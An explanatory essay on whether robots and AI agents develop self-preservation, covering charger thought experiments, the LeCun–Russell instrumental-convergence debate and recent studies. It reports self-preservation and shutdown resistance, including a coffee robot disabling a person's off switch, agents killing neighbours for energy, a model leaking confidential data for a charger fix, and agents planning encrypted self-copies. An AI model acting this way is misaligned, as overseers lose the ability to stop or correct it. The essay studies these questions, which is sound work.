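Suppose a robot can go in to its charger, where it will be fully charged and then switched off, or stay out, where it will earn 10 points and run for longer. A recharging reflex would send it in. So would a goal of having a full battery, since a robot rewarded only for charge can do no better than to be switched off fully charged. A robot whose goal was to earn points would stay out, and so would one whose goal was to keep running. To tell these two goals apart, we could offer 20 points for going in. The robot with the goal of earning points should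 then go in, while the one with the goal of running should still stay out.

The test is fair only if the robot can know what the charger does. A robot can't learn this by being switched off forever, so it would need indirect evidence, such as seeing other robots enter the charger and never move again. Rat poison works partly because it takes days to act, so a rat that eats it may still want to live as much as any other rat.

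The next case involves a threat unrelated to energy. A mechanical press hangs over part of the arena and will eventually crush any robot that works there. The battery is full, and 100 steps remain. Work under the press earns 3 points per step, but a robot there lasts only 50 steps on average. Work elsewhere earns 1 point per step and is safe. A robot whose goal is points should work under the press, where it can expect 150 points instead of 100, while a robot whose goal is survival should stay away. The press must be new to the robot. Otherwise, the robot might stay away only because training penalized it for going near. The agents in ForageWorld, for example, avoided predators, but they had met predators throughout training.

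Finally, suppose we move a robot to mains power. Its battery gauge still falls, but nothing happens at zero, and the robot has run past zero often enough to learn this. It should then stop recharging, whether its goal is to earn points or to survive. With either goal, it should protect its mains plug while there is work to do, but only a robot with a goal of survival should keep protecting the plug after the work has ended.

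| How we read the robot | Charger that switches it off for good | Press over the best work site | Mains power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflex | Goes in | Ignores the press | Keeps recharging |
| Wants charge for its own sake | Goes in | Ignores the press | Keeps recharging |
| Recharges as a means to points | Stays out, unless going in pays more | Works under the press if that pays more | Stops recharging, and protects the plug while there is work |
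| Wants to survive | Stays out, even at a cost in points | Stays away, even at a cost in points | Stops recharging, and always protects the plug |

A robot that behaved as predicted in the last row would nearly meet Bennett's unity condition, because staying out of a charger and guarding a plug have little in common except that they keep the robot running.

Floreano and Mondada do not report any of these tests on the 1996 Khepera. Their robot already met part of the third test's conditions, since it ran on mains power while it drove back and forth to a charger it did not physically need. But the program ended the trial at zero, so the robot never experienced running past that point. Letting the trial continue would be easy. The Khepera would almost certainly have kept recharging, because its connections were fixed. It would probably have failed the other two tests as well, since it had no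 way to recognize a deadly charger or a press. The tests would be more informative on a robot that can learn, such as the one Stovold, O'Keefe and Timmis built.

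## What recharging robots imply about self-preservation in AI agents

Most AI agents are language models connected to tools such as a web browser or a payment account. A language model is a program that learns from vast amounts of human writing to predict what text comes next. These agents have no battery, but they stop when they reach a spending limit, when their software crashes or when someone switches them off.

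Recharging robots bear on two opposite arguments about self-preservation in AI agents. One is that AI has no survival instinct because it did not evolve, and the other is that almost any capable agent will come to protect itself.

### The argument that AI did not evolve

The neuroscientist Tony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun made the first argument in 2019, in Scientific American's *Don’t Fear the Terminator*. It has three premises:

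1. Intelligence helps an agent reach its goals but doesn't supply the goals.
2. Animals have a survival instinct because natural selection favored those that had one.
3. AI systems have not gone through natural selection.

Zador and LeCun conclude that AI never needed a survival instinct and did not develop one. The psychologist Steven Pinker similarly argues in Popular Science's *We’re told to fear robots* that a designed system could just as easily resemble the shmoos, comic-strip creatures that barbecue themselves for people to eat.

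The first premise is reasonable, since a program can be very good at chess without having any other goal. But some goals are easy to acquire. Pinker's *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* explains purpose as control guided by the gap between a current state and a goal state. By that standard, a robot that recharges when its battery is low already has a purpose, though only that of having a full battery.

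The AI researcher Dan Hendrycks disputes the third premise. He argues that AI development is a form of natural selection, because AI systems vary, some do better than others, and developers copy features of the successful ones. In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich reply that AI development is closer to domestication, in which people deliberately choose traits such as docility. They agree with Hendrycks that superintelligent AI systems could be very dangerous if they competed and reproduced without human supervision.

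The Khepera experiment suggests that domestication is only partly reassuring. Floreano and Mondada selected controllers for driving fast and staying away from walls, much as a breeder selects dogs. This also selected for recharging, because robots that recharged could drive for longer. Breeding animals for useful work may likewise select for whatever keeps them working.

The bigger problem with Zador and LeCun's argument is that its conclusion doesn't follow. Even if every survival instinct so far came from natural selection, training might produce one in another way, just as airplanes can fly without having evolved as birds did.

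The robot experiments also give the argument some support. The Khepera's controllers evolved for 240 generations in an arena where a robot that ran out of charge lost most of its possible score, and nothing in the tests suggests a goal beyond staying charged. Evolving under a constant threat evidently doesn't guarantee a general survival goal.

### The argument that any capable agent will protect itself

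*Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces an online discussion in which Stuart Russell answered Zador and LeCun with a version of the instrumental convergence argument. He argued that an agent with an unfinished goal will keep itself running, even without a survival instinct, if it understands that stopping would prevent it from reaching the goal, has a way to avoid being stopped, and judges that the benefit of doing so outweighs the drawbacks.

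Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, thinks self-preservation will be very common in AI agents. He told Quanta Magazine for *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) that any sufficiently intelligent agent that can create subgoals will realize it has to survive to achieve the goals we give it.

Russell's example is a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. A person might switch it off on the way, but the robot can first press a button that disables the person. Suppose the coffee is worth 1 point and the chance of being switched off is *p*. The robot's expected reward is 1 − *p* points if it leaves the person alone and 1 point if it presses the button. It should therefore press the button, however small *p* is.

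LeCun replied that designers would put safeguards in the robot's objective. Zador added that attacking people is risky because they may retaliate. We can include both replies by supposing that pressing the button costs the robot *c* points and leaves a chance *q* that someone stops it anyway. It then expects 1 − *q* − *c* points, and should press the button only if

*p* > *q* + *c*.

A penalty of 0.02 points is enough to protect the person if the chance of being switched off is 1 percent, but it does almost nothing if the chance is 50 percent. Russell is right about his example, where *q* and *c* are both zero, so the disagreement is over how reliably developers can make the penalty large enough.

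LeCun thought people would have to be "unbelievably stupid" not to include safeguards. He added that Facebook, where he worked, had stopped maximizing clicks several years earlier. In response, Russell cited Facebook as an example of a company that had put the wrong objective into a very powerful system.

LeCun made another good point, that the robot has no reason to protect itself once it has delivered the coffee. We would expect this of a robot that recharges only to do its work. The point is less reassuring if the robot's job is to keep an office supplied with coffee for years.

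The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told Quanta Magazine that people don't behave as the argument implies. Someone who goes to get you a coffee doesn't start accumulating all the world's resources to make sure nobody can stop her. One can reply that she cares about many other things and would have to sacrifice too much of them to take such measures. That reply defends the argument's logic, but it also implies that an agent with enough other values might do very little to protect itself.

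### When the robots' result should carry over

The Khepera recharged even though its controller had no known way of predicting that it would stop earning points when its battery was empty, so it doesn't fit Russell's argument. Behavior that prolongs operation can therefore arise without being rewarded and without any reasoning about the future, as long as three conditions hold.

Scoring has to stop when the agent stops. If Floreano and Mondada had divided each robot's points by the number of steps it lasted, instead of by the full 150, selection would have worked slightly against recharging. By the estimates given earlier, a robot that drove well and never recharged would have averaged 0.7 points per step, while one that returned on time would have averaged only about 0.65, because it earned nothing while crossing the charger.

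For an agent to learn to avoid being stopped, its training has to include stops that lose it points. If every robot trial had ended after 50 steps, no robot would have lost points by running out of power, and recharging would only have wasted time.

Finally, the agent must be able to sense and affect whatever stops it. Sensing matters less if the surroundings never change. Seth's wall-following robots barely used their battery readings, but their fixed route happened to cross the charger often enough to keep them running.

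Even when all three conditions hold, we should expect protection only against the kinds of stops that occurred in training. An agent that can reason might also work out how to avoid a danger it has never met, but the robots provide no evidence that this happens.

### Which conditions hold for language models

In pretraining, the first stage of a language model's training, the model predicts each piece of existing text from what comes before it. Its predictions can't end the text early or reduce the number of predictions it makes, so the robots' result gives us no reason to expect self-preservation from this stage.

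Developers then train many models by reinforcement learning, sometimes on long tasks such as repairing software. An agent that crashes the computer it is working on, or runs out of allowed steps before finishing, usually gets little or no reward. It can often affect these outcomes and may be able to see how many steps remain. These conditions are much like the Khepera's. We might expect such an agent to learn to save its work, use fewer steps and avoid commands that would end its own program, even if no one rewards it for lasting longer.

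The shutdowns that worry people, such as a company retiring a model, happen after training has ended, so the model loses no reward that could change its weights.

| Condition | Khepera, 1996 | Predicting text | Training on long tasks | Retiring a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring stops when the agent stops | Yes | No | Usually | There is no score by then |
| Training includes such stops | Yes | No | Yes, as crashes and step limits | Not normally |
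| The agent can sense and affect the cause | Yes | No | Often | Only with the right information and tools |

A developer could include simulated retirements in training, but the effect would depend on which behavior was rewarded. Rewarding a model for accepting replacement would push it away from self-preservation. Developers rarely publish all their training tasks, so outsiders can't check how common simulated retirements are.

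Ezequiel Di Paolo, whose account of adaptivity came up earlier, thinks today's models lack something more basic: a body whose parts depend on one another and can fall apart. He told Quanta Magazine that an AI would care about its survival only if it had such a body. He imagines a robot that loses skills it doesn't use but can overheat when it uses them. A language model is in no such danger, because its output doesn't maintain the network that produces it.

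This is a good reason to doubt that a language model has anything at stake, but a model might still protect itself, as the steel robot does when it hides from its owner.

### Imitation, an explanation the older robots lacked

Unlike the Khepera robot, language models learn from text full of people trying to stay alive, and from fiction about machines that do the same. A well-known example is HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* that turns against its crew when they plan to disconnect it.

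*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) argues that a chatbot may seem concerned for its own survival because it is playing a character who would talk that way. The paper is mainly about models that have only learned to predict text, and it concedes that further training may blur the line between the actor and the character. It notes that some training on human feedback makes models express a desire for self-preservation more often, but still warns against taking such statements literally.

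Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has proposed a similar theory. Pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, real and fictional, and the helpful assistant that people talk to is one of them. IFLScience quotes the company as saying one of its models had most likely learned what to expect of AIs from science fiction. Anthropic responded by generating new stories in which the AI behaves well.

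There is experimental evidence that such text can change how a model behaves. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters on varying amounts of writing about AI. Adding documents about badly behaved AI made the models behave worse, while adding documents about well-behaved AI cut their misalignment scores from 45 percent to 9 percent. Later training weakened these effects but did not remove them. The results do not show that stories about AI caused any particular case of apparent self-preservation.

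Imitation explains where a behavior came from, and it can be true alongside the other readings. Someone might learn to fear sharks from a film and then really be afraid of them. A model could likewise learn a fixed response or a goal from stories. It could also do real harm while only playing a part, as Mitchell points out about models with access to people's bank accounts.

If a model is only imitating, though, its behavior should depend heavily on what kind of story its situation resembles. Describing the situation in different words could then change its behavior a great deal, even if the danger stayed the same.

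### A robot that could not dock

The modern case closest to the Khepera is *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025), in which language models controlled a wheeled robot much like a robot vacuum cleaner. Each model received camera images and a map, and chose actions such as driving half a meter, checking the battery or returning to the charging dock.

The benchmark had six tasks, including finding a package and delivering butter to someone in an office. Each model tried each task five times. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, succeeded 40 percent of the time, compared with 95 percent for people who steered the same robot through a web page.

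The best-known result came from an accident during development. The robot's battery was running low, the dock malfunctioned, and Claude Sonnet 3.5 kept receiving the same instruction to redock. At first it replied sensibly, reporting that docking had timed out with the battery at 19 percent and suggesting that someone check the dock.

After about 20 attempts, the model had filled pages of the log with comically despairing text. It wrote that it was having an "existential crisis", described a therapy session for a robot with "docking anxiety", and wrote lyrics about its troubles to a tune from the musical *Cats*. It also quoted HAL's line, "I'm afraid I can't do that, Dave."

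The model's replies grew more frantic as its failures accumulated, while the battery readings in the log stayed at 19 percent and 14.11 volts. If low charge alone had caused the outburst, the first reply should have been as frantic as the twenty-fifth. A hungry animal might also become more agitated as its attempts to get food fail, so this pattern doesn't completely rule out a drive for charge. An experimenter could test for one by giving the model an equally hopeless task with a full battery, such as opening a locked door.

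The instrumental reading is hard to assess because the model was told to dock, so we can't tell whether it would have tried to recharge without being asked. Something like a reflex may have contributed, since a language model tends to continue in the style of the text it has just read, which here included its own jokes. Imitation best explains the content, which borrows from HAL, *Hamlet* and Descartes.

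Sharrock and colleagues could not reproduce the episode in newer models. Claude Sonnet 4 used more capital letters and emojis after each failure but wrote nothing comparable. If the outburst was an early sign of a survival goal that grows with capability, we would expect the newer model to react at least as strongly.

In a follow-up inspired by the incident, the researchers made models believe that the battery was low and the charger broken, then offered to fix the charger in return for confidential information from an office. Claude Opus 4.1 sent a picture of a laptop screen, possibly without realizing that the document on it was confidential. GPT-5 refused to share a picture but revealed where the laptop was.

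Sharrock and colleagues don't report making the same requests with a full battery, so we can't say that the offer influenced either model. GPT-5 also said it would go to the dock to recharge afterward, which is odd if it believed the charger was broken.

### Agents that need energy in a simulated world

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) placed language model agents with simulated batteries on a 30-by-30 grid. Moving used 2 units of energy, staying still used 1, and reaching an energy source added 50. Agents could also share energy, reproduce, or kill a neighbor and take its energy. Masumori and Ikegami told each agent that it would die if its energy fell below zero, but didn't tell it to survive.

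In Masumori and Ikegami's harshest test, two agents started side by side with 20 units of energy each and no energy sources. In another test, a single agent was told to collect treasure to the north. Seven of the eight models they tested obeyed every time when there was no poison in the way. The researchers then put a poison zone in front of the treasure and warned that any agent that entered it would soon die.

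| Model | Attacked its neighbor | Attacked when told it was a game | Shared energy | Obeyed despite the poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 17% | 0% | 33% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 33% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0% | 17% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 0% | 83% | 33% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% | 0% | 100% |
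| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 0% | 83% |

*The sharing figures come from the version without the game sentence.*

Masumori and Ikegami call this the first evidence of "genuine survival instincts" in such agents, and some of their findings support that reading. The two-agent test had no task or score, so staying alive couldn't have been a means to either. The agents that refused to cross the poison also gave up their only chance at the treasure, which an agent pursuing only the treasure would not do.

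If a single survival goal explained the results, models that killed to stay alive should also have avoided the poison. Only GPT-4o usually did both. Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked in half of its trials but entered the poison every time it was told to. Claude 3.5 Haiku usually avoided the poison but gave its energy away. Other values may explain some of this, since a model could have a survival goal and still refuse to kill. Still, Hinde made a similar complaint about thirst, that measures of a single drive should rise and fall together.

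GPT-4o's attack rate fell from 83 to 17 percent when Masumori and Ikegami added one sentence telling the agent that it was a player in a simulation game. The rules for energy use and the danger stayed the same. Masumori and Ikegami suggest that the model had taken the original threat seriously and relaxed once it thought it was playing. Imitation explains the change at least as well, because characters in a story about starvation behave differently from characters in a story about a game. A fixed response to certain words would also explain it.

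The sample is small, however. The percentages and reported spread fit six trials per condition, so attacks probably fell from five to one. Chance alone would produce a difference that large about 8 percent of the time.

Masumori and Ikegami also tested their wording by removing the word "kill" from the description of an attack, and saw similar behavior. They don't report removing the word "die". If an agent were told only that it would receive no more turns after its energy ran out, it would face the same outcome, but the prompt would read much less like a story.

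The researchers trace the behavior to human writing, which they describe as full of reasoning about survival. They say it is still unclear whether the agents formed real goals or reproduced sophisticated patterns. Either way, the explanation differs from the Khepera's, because these models had not trained in a world where running out of energy lowered their score. They must have already had the tendency before they were tested.

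### Newer models and longer experiments

In 2026, several projects put newer models under similar pressure. In one, *TerraLingua*, simulated agents know how much energy and lifetime they have left. Two of them stole energy from each other. One called its theft self-defense, and the other created a log to document the dispute.

Hansen, Tonini and colleagues (2026), in *The Energy Society*, made thinking itself use energy. Five small language models earned energy by answering exam questions and shut down at zero unless another agent donated some. Each piece of text, or token, that an agent generated had a price, so the cost of generating *T* tokens was

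*C* = 0.015 × *T* × √*S*,

where *S* is the size of the model in billions of adjustable numbers. An answer of 2,000 tokens cost a model of size 4 about 60 units and a model of size 9 about 90. An easy question paid 200.

Hansen and colleagues instructed the agents to stay active, so the experiment can't show that they would have tried to do so on their own. The agents were also not always good at it. The larger models used more energy than they earned, even without the extra energy deduction for size. When instructed to maximize the whole group's energy, some agents gave away so much to revive others that they shut down themselves. Their stated objective evidently mattered more than any built-in concern for staying on.

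Other tests involve replacement rather than energy. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) measures how often self-preservation distorts a model's judgment when a better candidate is available. A consistent decision-maker would score 0 percent. Most of the models scored well above that, but one of Anthropic's Sonnet models scored only 3.5 percent while doing very well on a test of scientific knowledge, so the bias is not an inevitable result of capability. The bias was greatest when the candidate was only slightly better, which is also when a biased decision is easiest to excuse.

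*Survive at All Costs* (2026) comes closer to inspecting the controller. It links risky behavior under threat to a "persona vector", a pattern in a model's internal activity that corresponds to a character trait, here self-preservation. Such a pattern would show that the behavior has an identifiable internal basis, but it would not rule out imitation, because a model playing a character also has to represent that character's traits internally.

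The evidence on shutdown is similarly open to dispute. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) found that some models sometimes interfere with their own shutdown. Possible explanations include an unfinished task, ambiguous instructions and self-preservation.

The longest experiment, which covers about 12 weeks, ran outside any simulation. In *OpenLife*, Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) gave six agents memory, internet access and a budget, and treated running out of money as death. The agents ran on models including Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4.

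At first, the agents mostly reacted to messages. In late April, the researchers removed the software's built-in instruction not to pursue self-preservation. They also began telling the agents that they were "artificial life, living in the real world". Activity that the agents started on their own then rose steeply. Masumori and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate spontaneous behavior from the effect of this new description. The agents could also read about the project they were part of, which gave them a role to act out.

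The agents also went well beyond recharging when they designed a scheme in which the group would confirm that an agent's host computer had failed before an encrypted copy of the agent could move elsewhere. The scheme addresses a danger other than an empty budget, so it comes closer to the strict definition of self-preservation than anything the Khepera did. But an agent playing the part of artificial life might propose the same scheme.

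The agents were much worse at earning money. They started with a fixed balance of $600, and none earned enough to keep running before it ran out. From May 9, the researchers kept them running with an allowance of $15 a day. One agent eventually sold a book of its essays for $5. Masumori and colleagues partly blame an internet built for human users, but they also found that a model that competently solves assigned problems is much weaker at finding and solving problems that would keep it running.
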